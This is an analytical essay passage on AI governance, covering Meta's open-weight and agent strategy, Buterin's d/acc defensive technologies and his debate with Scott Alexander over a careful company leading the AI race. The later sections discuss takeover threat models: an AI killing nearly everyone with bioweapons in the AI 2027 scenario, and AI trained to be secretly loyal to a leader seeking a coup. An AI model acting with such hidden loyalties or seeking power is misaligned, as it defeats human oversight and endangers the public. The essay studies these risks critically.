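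Trajano and Luyt draw a warning from Facebook's history. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a way to give everyone useful tools and information. Trajano and Luyt judge that Facebook benefited most. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt say that subsidised access did not cause the harm, and they blame rapid expansion with poor moderation. Free AI agents could spread just as quickly, and Meta would again have to look after users in many languages and political systems at once.

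Advertising gives Meta a more immediate reason to favour its own interests. According to PPC Land, Meta took $59.36 billion in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. Zuckerberg's letter never uses the word "advertising". AFP puts Meta's daily users at more than 3.6 billion, so advertisers paid roughly $16 for each of them in three months. A loyal shopping agent would ignore sponsored results and buy whatever suited its owner best, which would give advertisers less reason to pay Meta to reach that owner. Meta could make up the loss from subscribers but not from people using the free version, so it would be most tempted to let advertisers influence the free agent.

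### Can Meta's defenders answer this?

One reply is that WhatsApp shows Meta can limit its own power. Meta cannot read the messages on this enormous service, although they would be valuable to an advertising company. This is good evidence that Meta is serious about the private mode. It is a weaker answer to the platform objection, because encryption would stop Meta from reading what users tell their agents but not from changing how the agents behave.

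Downloadable models are a much better answer. Meta can't control how someone runs Glimmer offline, and that person can also choose another developer's model. Arab48 reports test results from Meta in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, though Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. His second claim is too strong, because people who can run a model without its maker's permission benefit too. But Lane is right to want competition, because Meta would still decide how to train the model that everyone started from.

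The platform objection therefore applies to Meta's hosted agents but hardly to the models people run themselves. Most people will probably use the hosted agents, because an app is much easier to set up than a downloaded model and Muse Wonder is available only in hosted form. Downloadable models still help these people a little, because Meta has to treat its users better if they can leave.

Critics of the letter dwell on how much Meta stands to gain from it, but that does not affect whether Zuckerberg's premises about conflicting values and the balance of power are true. Vaccine manufacturers, for example, profit from the true belief that vaccines work. Meta's interests are a reason to check its factual claims carefully, and they also help to predict how long its openness will last.

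In 2024, Meta's interests were a reason for optimism that it would keep releasing its models openly. Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not depend on selling access to AI models, so that, as Nolan quotes him, "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way it would for closed providers. But Meta now sells access to its models and offers paid subscriptions to its agent. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promoted the new model Muse Ember by claiming that it matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Now that Meta competes on price, it could lose sales if other firms can host its models, so the reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 is weaker than it was.

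Patience suggests that Meta has a newer commercial reason for openness, because downloadable models get its technology onto hardware it does not control. This gives Meta a reason to release small models that run on personal computers. It gives Meta little incentive to release its best model, which is too large for most people's machines and which customers will pay to use. If Patience is right, Meta would keep releasing small models, and perhaps large ones it has already surpassed, while selling the best. This fits what Meta has done since August, but so does Wang's explanation that Meta holds back its strongest models partly for security.

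If Meta stopped releasing weights, people could keep using Glimmer and Muse Spark Open for as long as they liked. But those models would gradually fall behind, and anyone who needed a newer one would have to find another developer willing to release its weights or go back to renting access.

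## What is d/acc and how is it meant to work?

Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on who has superintelligence, but Buterin is at least as interested in what people build with it. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that people can live safely without a strong ruler when attacking is hard and defending is easy, so d/acc puts decentralised defences first. Effective altruists already called part of this differential technology development, and Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

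Defence supports freedom because people who cannot protect themselves want an authority to find and stop attackers, which usually takes surveillance and force. There is less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to police people who might spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

Buterin also thinks leaderless groups are bad at punishing people. He once advised Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source projects, and proposed letting users pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support. A good defence can therefore help by sparing them from having to decide what to punish.

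In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin defends combining decentralisation, defence and acceleration by considering what happens when each is missing. He argues that spreading technology without favouring defence leaves people open to catastrophe, or to a protector who never gives up power. Defence under central control fails if those in control are themselves the danger, and a general slowdown lets whoever cheats on it get ahead.

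### Mountains, steppes and islands

Buterin's main historical example is Switzerland, which gives its provinces a great deal of power and settles major questions by referendum. Many residents do not know who the president is. He credits the country's mountains with much of its survival. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott found societies that used the terrain to stay out of reach of states. The Eurasian steppe is the opposite case, because horse archers could cross it easily and its peoples had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin also borrows the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between continental powers and maritime ones, which can trade by sea and are hard to invade because of the water.

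McDow adds, on the personal blog *Terra Manifesta*, that China and Russia are both authoritarian and both suffered at the hands of nomadic horse archers. He is uneasy about how neatly the idea fits what he already believed.

He is right to be uneasy. These cases make it plausible that safety from invasion helps free government survive, but they are a few examples chosen because they fit. Mountains and seas keep invaders out, but they don't determine how the people inside treat one another. Afghanistan is mountainous and very hard to conquer, and the Taliban govern it. Japan's shoguns ruled an island country strictly for more than 250 years. Swiss men did not give women the vote in federal elections until 1971.

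In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin named the British Empire as a maritime power of the freer, more open sort. But the sea that protected Britain also left its navy free to conquer other peoples. If only one country is safe from attack, it can attack others at little risk, so Buterin's argument holds only if nearly everyone has good defences.

Castles show the same thing on a smaller scale. They were excellent defences, but lords owned them, and the peasants outside had little protection from the lord. Buterin writes that he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval feudalism. The history supports only the modest claim that free government is easier to sustain when ordinary people have the defences, and it doesn't show that better defences will make an unfree government freer.

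### The map of technologies

Buterin divides defence into physical and digital, then divides each in two. In the physical world, he separates protecting large things, such as cities and power supplies, from protecting against small things, mainly viruses. In the digital world, he separates threats by how easily people could agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defence" for cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as someone emptying another person's bank account, and "info defence" for cases where people disagree much more, such as which posts are misleading.

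His 2025 version of the map adds a scale from surviving to thriving, because the same tools often help people do both. Solar panels and batteries can keep a village's lights on when the grid fails, and they also make ordinary economic growth cleaner.

### Stopping a disease without lockdowns

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

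Airborne viruses build up in a closed room as an infected person breathes and talks. Filters remove them by drawing the air through fine fibres. Far-ultraviolet lamps damage them with wavelengths that barely get past the outer layer of dead skin, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on, though researchers are still studying the long-term effects. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that good filtering could cut the time a particle stays in the air from an hour to a minute. He thought this might cut R by half or more, since almost all transmission happens indoors.

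He applied this to an imaginary plague that kills 45 per cent of its victims and has an R of 18. Halving R would leave it at 9, and the plague would still spread explosively. To bring R below 1 and stop the plague, the measures together would have to prevent more than 94 per cent of infections.

Buterin's 2025 essay includes a story set in 2042 in which 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. If this cut transmission by 60 per cent, which is a generous assumption, R would fall from 9 to 3.6 and the plague would keep spreading. For a virus that started with an R of 4, filtering would bring R down to 2 and the precautions would bring it to 0.8, so the outbreak would die out. Filters and voluntary precautions could plausibly stop something like early Covid, but stopping the worst case would also take vaccines.

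Detecting an outbreak early would give people more time to prepare defences. Laboratories can test sewage for genetic traces of a pathogen, and a project called EPIWATCH searches public data for signs of an outbreak. Buterin thinks that analysing public data might have caught Covid a month sooner. If hobbyists in many countries did this work, a government would also find it hard to hide an outbreak. He concedes that sewage tests would catch a modified version of Covid much more easily than an entirely new pathogen, because laboratories have already tuned them to Covid's genetic sequence. He would like clinics everywhere to make a vaccine from open instructions within weeks of scientists sequencing a virus, ideally as a nasal spray that people could give themselves.

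Progress has been slow. In 2024 Buterin complained that the vaccine programmes had stalled and that hardly anyone was seriously trying to install air filters, although he thought such measures might need at most $5 billion of government money. In January 2025 he reported progress on open-source vaccines and "growing recognition" of the value of healthy indoor air, but recognition does not mean that filters are being widely installed. This is also his own assessment of a field he has helped to fund.

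### Computer security

With formal verification, programmers prove mathematically that a program always has some property, for example that a payment program never creates money from nothing. Testing, by contrast, shows that the program worked in the cases they tried. A proof covers only the properties they thought to specify, and it assumes that the hardware works as described.

Secure hardware limits the damage when something goes wrong. Many phones keep their secret keys on a separate chip, so a hacker who takes over the rest of the phone can't copy them.

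Buterin expects AI to help defenders in cybersecurity. If everyone had an extremely good bug-finding tool, developers could run it before publishing their code, and attackers who ran the same tool later would find nothing. This argument is good for new software whose developers run the tool, but much weaker for the old, unmaintained software in hospitals and factories.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Suppose a website wants to allow one account per person. A visitor's phone could use the digital signature in her passport to prove that she is a citizen of some country, and produce a code that is the same every time she returns. The site could block that code if she sent spam, but it would never learn her name.

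People already use such proofs. Zupass, an app for tickets and memberships, had hundreds of users at a gathering in Montenegro in 2023 and thousands at a conference later that year. In January 2025 Buterin listed government identity documents and social media among the newer uses.

Ethereum has become less decentralised in some respects. ForkLog's *Buterin Advocates a Return to Ethereum's Core Values* (2026) quotes Buterin's promise in January 2026 to "take back lost ground in terms of self-sovereignty and trustlessness". He wanted to make it easier again for people to run a full node, a program that checks the blockchain on their own computer, so that they don't have to trust a company to do it. If this can happen to a network designed to be decentralised, it can probably happen to other d/acc technologies too.

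### Local models and private payments

In February 2026 Buterin proposed applying these tools to AI. He wanted better software for running language models on people's own computers, and private payments for using larger models on somebody else's server. A user would put down a deposit, and her computer would attach to each request a zero-knowledge proof that the deposit covers the cost. The company running the model would be paid without learning who she was or that two requests came from the same person.

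This would solve part of the problem with hosted agents such as Meta's. A company can't build a profile of a customer it can't recognise, and it can't change a model that runs on her laptop. But the company would still read each request she sends it, and a letter that mentions her street and employer may identify her.

Buterin had already argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that people need software that protects their interests against the applications they use. His example was Rabby, a cryptocurrency wallet that simulates a payment and shows the user the result before she approves it. He hoped AI assistants would do the same for everything people do online, if someone could build a business that depended on keeping users happy in the long run.

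Private payments would also protect bad users. A company could still refuse an obviously dangerous request, but it would be much harder for it to notice that one customer had split a dangerous project into fifty innocent-looking questions.

### Community Notes: fact-checking without an editor

Buterin's favourite example of info defence is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows the notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, without an editor choosing between them.

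At first Twitter simply required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be "helpful", and researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. The replacement comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name. Their model predicts the rating that each person *u* will give each note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

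predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is than the others. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The last term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness, the support that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers the raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without anyone labeling them left-wing or right-wing.

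X shows a note if i_n is high enough. The basic version of the published rules sets the threshold at 0.40, and X has added further checks over the years.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have a viewpoint of −1. Everyone is equally generous, so i_u is 0, and μ is 0.2.

| | Helpful ratings, +1 group | Helpful ratings, −1 group | Helpful ratings overall | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
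|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Factual note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the partisan note, 0.2 + i_n + f_n has to equal 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n has to equal 0, which gives i_n = 0.3. For the factual note both sums have to equal 0.7, so the viewpoint term disappears and i_n is 0.5. The partisan note is more popular, but X shows the factual one. (The real model also penalises large values, especially of i_n, so a note needs more agreement than this simple version implies.)

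The notes the method selects seem to work well. Wojcik and colleagues showed randomly chosen survey respondents a misleading post with or without a note, and those who saw a note selected by the algorithm understood the facts better. Twitter users who saw such notes were also significantly less likely to share the post. The researchers worked for Twitter, but outsiders can check a good deal because X publishes the code and the ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), for example, describes running the official code on every rating up to 5 May 2026.

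Buterin checked for himself by reading the notes with the most extreme scores. One of the highest-scoring notes for helpfulness corrected a post by the novelist Stephen King, who had said Covid was killing over 1,000 people a day. The figure was for a month. The correction suited one political side, but people on both sides accepted it.

### Slow notes and missing notes

The biggest weakness of Community Notes is speed. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The median note took 6.2 hours from being written to being rated helpful, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone writes one. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a longer median of 18.1 hours, while a post gets half its reposts within about 6.25 hours on average. If reposting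 declines exponentially, roughly 87 per cent of reposts happen before a note appears at 18.1 hours.

Most Community Notes never appear. *Community Notes* (2025) found that, in languages with more than 1,000 notes, raters judged an average of 10.9 per cent helpful, and 5.83 per cent in Polish. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the overall share had been falling since May 2024. A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, since many of the hidden notes may deserve to stay hidden. But languages with fewer notes tend to have lower rates, more likely because they lack raters than because their notes are worse.

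AI can help write notes. X now lets AI systems submit them, and Arora and colleagues describe a field test in which raters preferred the AI's notes to human notes on the same posts. But people still have to rate every note, so the shortage of raters may get worse.

Arora and colleagues tried to save effort by reusing notes from X on Bluesky, a rival network that lets independent services label posts. They searched Bluesky for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them. Nearly half of the 916 matching posts appeared after X had approved a note, so those posts could have carried a label from the start. The automatic matching still needs work, because more than a quarter of the notes it attached did not apply to the post.

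Labels from independent services would also remove a form of central control that remains in Community Notes. There is no chief editor, but X decides who can contribute and can change the code or close the programme. Meta has the same control over its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Attackers are also a concern, and Buterin said in 2024 that people suspected Russia of using large numbers of accounts to get notes taken down.

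Requiring agreement between opposing sides can also let through a mistake that both sides share, or block a true note that infuriates one of them. This is probably acceptable on a social network, where the alternative is usually an editor whom half the users distrust. It would be a much bigger problem if a government used a similar system to decide whether an AI model was dangerous.

### Prediction markets

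Buterin likes prediction markets for questions that can't wait. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent. Someone with good reason to believe the chance is 80 per cent can expect to make 20 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price towards 80 cents. In Buterin's 2042 story, people start to worry when the price on a market implies a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases.

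Buterin called 2024 a breakout year for prediction markets. He admits that few people trade on anything except the most famous events, which makes prices for other events unreliable. He hopes AI traders will trade on those too. A market also needs a question with a clear answer, and "is this photograph misleading?" often doesn't have one.

He has suggested combining the two systems by giving more weight to Community Notes raters whose early votes match the consensus two days later. This might speed things up, but it would also reward raters for guessing what others will think.

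### Physical resilience

Buterin argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, not from the blasts and radiation. He therefore wants to help towns produce their own solar power, food and perhaps vaccines, so that they can manage without distant suppliers. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded.

Starlink is a strange choice for a decentralist because, although it needs few cables on the ground, a single company, SpaceX, can switch it off. A solar panel fits d/acc better because it works for decades after installation without anyone's permission.

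Solar power is also the part of this field that has advanced furthest. Buterin credits decades of concern about climate change, which led governments and companies to fund the research, and he cites this example to argue against Andreessen's faith in markets. In his 2025 essay, he praises solar power and batteries but writes almost nothing about local food production.

### Who funds and builds it?

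Much of the money for the health work came from a huge gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that Buterin received in 2021. He passed a large part of it to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity, expecting the donation to raise $25 million at most, but it raised about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent over half on Covid and on medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to Balvi, a fund for work against airborne diseases. Balvi has paid for research on far-ultraviolet light, cheap air testing, masks and vaccines, and it insists that the projects be open source.

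Investors have taken some interest too. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a defensive-technology programme that paid people's living costs for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders, in return for an option to invest $250,000. Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, held a day of talks on subjects from secure cryptocurrency to longevity, which ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). By February 2026 Gitcoin had published *The d/acc Market Map* (2026), a guide to working systems that fit the description of d/acc.

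A map like this shows that such systems exist, but not that d/acc caused anyone to build them. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something, people in Ethereum often relabel what they were already doing. He estimated that their response was roughly 10 per cent new behaviour and 90 per cent new description.

The harder problem is that d/acc rules out a common way of making money. A company that controls a vaccine or a network can charge for it, and Buterin wants nobody to have that control, so he spends a lot of time on ways to fund public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to charge for. Gitcoin uses quadratic funding, which tops up donations to favour projects with many small donors, but critics complained that it became a popularity contest.

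Vitalik Buterin's newer idea is deep funding. Jurors compare two projects at a time, because people are bad at putting an absolute value on anything so large. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether it was 2,000 birds or 200,000. AI models then estimate all the comparisons the jurors didn't have time to make, and the models that best match the jurors determine how the funding is divided.

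The scheme is clever, but Buterin conceded in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. The largest sum for his own health work came from a windfall, which nobody can plan to repeat.

### Don't most tools help attackers too?

Many technologies can be used for both attack and defence. Ukraine has almost no navy, but Buterin says it cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He counts this as a success for defence, but the same weapons could blockade a peaceful country. A missile shield can also make its owner more willing to start a war. This makes Buterin warier of military technology, since weapons built for a war that people support may later be used in one they don't support.

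Buterin's general reply is that a distinction can be useful even if some cases are unclear. People argue about whether high taxes reduce freedom, but still find the word useful. Nuclear weapons clearly favour attack, and he counts nuclear power as neutral.

This reply works well for air filters, which are of very little use to an attacker, but it is much weaker for AI. General tools, such as a model that finds bugs or designs proteins, help both sides, and they are central to the subject. Whether they favour defence depends largely on who gets them first and who can act faster on the results. A developer could favour defence by giving a bug finder to the people who maintain important software a month before releasing it to everyone else. But someone would have to hold the tool back for that month, which is a small amount of the central control that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

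*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) describes Buterin as sorting technologies by whether they favour defence and whether a small group can use them. An air filter meets both criteria. A missile shield is defensive but takes a state to build, while an engineered virus is offensive and might need only a few people. Buterin's principle doesn't settle which criterion should take priority when the two conflict.

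The cryptographer Wei Dai made a more worrying objection, that AI will speed up every line of research at once, and if even one strongly favours attack, that could destroy civilisation. When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours put this to Buterin, he answered that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he doubts that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was more worried about the transition, because rapid change upsets old military balances and tempts people to gamble.

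Buterin's answer works when the strong defence stands between the attacker and the harm. Secure computers would stop an AI system that had to hack a laboratory to make a virus, but not a person who already had a laboratory. The interviewer added that engineers can patch a computer as soon as they find a flaw, but nobody can patch the human body that way. Buterin accepted that attackers and defenders could both make sudden leaps in biology, and was open to slowing down particular fields if defence proved insufficient.

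Buterin has found one objection most compelling: filters and verified software might take decades to spread, and superintelligence might arrive in five years. So in 2025 he proposed legal liability and a hardware pause as stopgaps while people build the defences.

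## Is it safer for one careful group to lead?

Somebody will have the strongest AI while people build Buterin's defences. In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, Scott Alexander argued that it should be a company that takes the danger seriously. Buterin's reply four weeks later was unusually personal because Alexander has been one of his heroes since Buterin was a teenager.

### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

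Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause in AI development. He thinks it probably won't happen, and Plan C is his label for everything people might do without it. Buterin summarises the version they are arguing about in four steps:

1. Companies that worry about alignment race to widen their lead over companies that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause.
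3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander opposes a view he calls SURA, which holds that careful companies must stop even if their rivals don't, that worried employees must quit even if they work on alignment, and that a worried country must restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

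As Mowshowitz reconstructs the argument, Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and ways to verify a pause, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people all leave, Plan C is a much weaker fallback when Plan A fails. Alexander expects a large share of humanity's good outcomes to come through Plan C, so he thinks SURA gives up too much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, which would remove the danger, and that without one the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. The overall risk is then 27 per cent. If the careful companies stop and the risk without a pause rises to 50 per cent, the chance of a pause has to reach 46 per cent to keep the overall risk the same. If the risk without a pause rises only to 35 per cent, a 23 per cent chance of a pause is enough. Alexander's argument therefore works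 only if careful companies are a lot safer than careless ones, or if resignations have little effect on politics.

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks moderate amounts of quitting and speaking out would probably help even Plan C.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander chose the weakest kind of pause to attack. A company could stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the runs if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but keep its people. Alexander prefers pauses that companies agree on. Irving doubts that promising "we will stop if you do" is easier than stopping first, because a company that made this promise would later have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence.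 Irving's version seems better than either extreme, provided the company's lead is long enough to survive a failed attempt.

### Buterin's case against Plan C

Buterin's post begins with the morality he learned from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, which asked people to behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. One essay called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for both sides. Buterin adds that both sides in a conflict often have good reason to think they are right. He quotes a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's "block size war", a dispute over how many transactions the network should handle, in which two sincere camps could not both get their way.

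In the second part, Buterin argues that Plan C is the opposite of these ideals. Any company can decide that it is the good one and must therefore win, so companies that are wrong about themselves can use the same reasoning. He compares the plan to an American entrepreneur's tweet, which he considers openly domineering. He finds Alexander's plan much more thoughtful, but thinks the two are functionally the same, since in both the good side builds dangerous AI quickly to stay ahead of the bad side.

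This describes the race fairly, but the plans are supposed to end differently. A company that wanted to dominate would use its lead to do so, while a company following Plan C would stop and work on safety. But outsiders can't tell which kind a company is until they see whether it stops.

In the third part, Buterin argues that AI circles around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, roughly from looking for terms that most people could accept to relying on a trusted few. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his worry that the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and keep shrinking the trusted group. His account is plausible, but it is a claim about people's motives, and Alexander could be right about Plan C even if his social circle has changed as Buterin describes.

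### When every company thinks it is the careful one

The fourth part criticises individual weak points in *Against SURA*. Buterin traces these to the same outlook and does not consider them central. According to EconoTimes, he doubts, among other premises, that anyone can align a very powerful system and that a leader can keep control of it in a high-pressure race.

His best practical objection is that several groups might follow Plan C at once and start to see one another as the threat. This could happen even if none of them wanted money or power. Suppose two companies each think their own AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other's has a 20 per cent chance. If neither hurries, each is equally likely to finish first, so each puts the overall risk at 15 per cent. A company that hurries will beat one that doesn't, but it has to skip some testing, which adds two percentage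 points to its risk. Each company then sees the overall risk like this:

| | Rival does not hurry | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company does not hurry** | 15% | 22% |
| **Company hurries** | 12% | 17% |

Hurrying looks safer whatever the rival does. So both companies hurry, and both think the world is in more danger than if neither had.

An agreement between the careful companies to slow down would solve this, and the second step of Plan C is such an agreement. But each company would have to let someone check that it had slowed down, and trust that person with its most valuable secrets. Alexander accepts that the careful companies may fail to agree.

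Buterin also doubts that the winner would share the gains with the world. According to EconoTimes, he complains that the big laboratories' redistribution plans focus on their own countries' populations and include nothing enforceable worldwide. A foreign country can hold a company to a promise only while the country has something the company needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan could demand binding terms now because they supply chip-making machines and chips, but most countries have no comparable leverage.

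### Open-weight laboratories and the transparent sandbox

The fifth part explains Buterin's sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. Critics call these laboratories "distillation attackers" because they train on the answers of stronger models, but he finds the insult hard to take seriously. According to EconoTimes, his reason is that without open models, many countries and institutions would depend on a few firms politically and for defence.

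That is a good reason for a Brazilian ministry to want open weights, but a weaker reason to rely on the laboratories that publish them. A company that publishes its weights this year can stop next year, and the Chinese government has more influence over a Chinese laboratory than any foreign user does.

In the last part, Buterin asks how he would approach safety if he took superintelligence more seriously and were more opposed to open weights, but kept the morality of Alexander's old essays. One of his proposals that would suit someone with those views is a "transparent sandbox", which EconoTimes says would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control all of them.

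A language model passes text through a sequence of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. Suppose computers in Switzerland hold the first half of the layers and computers in Singapore hold the rest. To produce each word, the Swiss computers do the first half of the calculation and send the result to Singapore, where computers finish it and send back the word. Neither site can run the model alone, and either government can stop it by switching off its half.

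The distance would slow the model down. A signal needs about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through a cable and back, so one conversation could proceed at roughly ten words a second, which is faster than most people read. But an agent that had to write a million words one after another would need more than a day.

Splitting the weights after training would not be enough, because whoever trained the model could have kept a full copy. The countries would have to divide the training too, which is much harder over long distances because the sites have to exchange far more data. A government could also threaten to switch off its half to get its way on something unrelated. Still, the sandbox is an interesting idea because it would let countries share authority over a model without letting everyone download it. A careful company could also put its model in a sandbox during Plan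 C, which would give outsiders a veto over what it did with its lead.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. Alexander repeats that he would prefer everyone to pause or, failing that, the careful companies to pause. If both attempts fail, he does not see why the better side should surrender. He likewise opposes war but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but does not want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs.

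Pace offers different analogies. In one, Mexico's drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it has managed to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of analogies differ on whether winning is safe. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger humanity, but a careful company's superintelligence might, which is why Alexander wants time to work on it. Pace's analogies are better on this point. But the Mexican example also includes a government that can stop both sides, and Alexander is asking what to do if no such authority acts.

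Buterin seems to share Alexander's doubts about a pause. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reported in early November that Buterin considered attempts to slow AI hopeless. This view is hard to reconcile with the worldwide hardware pause he proposed in 2025. It also means he can't answer Plan C simply by recommending Plan A, and has to show that the world would be safer if AI were more widely spread. EconoTimes reports that SURA is only one of the options he presents to employees who think their work is too dangerous, along with moving to work that is entirely for society's benefit and leaving the field quietly.

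### Fast and slow takeoff

The argument dates to December 2015, when OpenAI was founded with a plan to share its research widely. Alexander responded within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a Dr Good, who would test a powerful AI program before running it, and a Dr Amoral, who would run it at once. If the program is public, he argued, Dr Amoral runs it first, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

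Alexander conceded that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because nobody could then gain too much power by being its only owner. But he expected a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from below human intelligence to far above it. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, partly agreed. Discussing the essay in a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

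How much a lead matters depends on takeoff speed. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to superintelligence, a company six months behind is never far behind in ability. If that transition takes six months, the leader has superintelligence by the time the follower reaches human level.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was probably good. Openness about source code and scientific results worried him more, because it could tighten the race just as advanced AI arrived. In a tight enough race, any developer that slows down for safety will lose. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months on testing and stay ahead, but a company with a one-month lead can't. Bostrom did not reach a simple verdict, because he recognised that openness also makes it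 less likely that one developer will dominate everyone else.

Alexander has since described something between the two extremes in an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He assumes a takeoff in which, for about a year, jumps as large as that from one numbered GPT model to the next come every few months. Only after that might they come every few days. If each jump took three months, a company six months ahead would be two generations ahead. That might give it excellent AI researchers to work on alignment, but it would also make the company very powerful.

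In the same comment, Alexander asks whether alignment would remain unsolved after 10,000 copies of GPT-6 had worked on it for a subjective century, or a million years of research in total. To fit that century into a six-month lead, each copy would have to think 200 times as fast as a person, and faster thinking would not shorten experiments that need large training runs. So even on Alexander's view, the length of the lead could determine whether Plan C works.

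Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which one American company automates its own research and pulls far ahead. In one of its two endings, the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts much of the scenario for the sake of argument but objects that in it the leading AI becomes vastly more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. A world with technology that advanced could also have much better medicine, air filtering and computer security. If so, helping one well-meaning power to win is less attractive than spreading those defences.

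This is a real gap in the scenario. But Buterin's reply is much stronger if takeoff lasts ten years than if it lasts one, because defences spread slowly even after an AI has designed them.

### What a leader could do with the lead

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the strongest case that concentration is dangerous. It argues that even a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous if it obeyed the wrong person.

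One familiar danger is that a leader with capable AI no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials. A company's head could also have its AI trained to be secretly loyal to him, and that loyalty would pass unnoticed into the systems the company sells to the army. And if only one small group has the best AI, it can put millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and new weapons while everyone else has only weaker AI.

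Plan C creates the last of these conditions on purpose. In its third step, one or a few companies have by far the most capable AI and have not released it, so everyone else has to rely on their restraint. Their motives could make this more dangerous, because a company that believes its rivals are about to destroy the world has a strong reason to break into their data centres, and perhaps to take over the government that is failing to stop them. Leaders who did this would end up with sole power even if they were entirely sincere.

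But this is an argument against exclusive control more than for open weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, testing it for secret loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. A company could give legislators, courts and outside auditors access to its best model without publishing the weights. Publishing them would give more people comparable AI to resist a coup, but it would also help groups planning one elsewhere.

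### How open release shortens the lead

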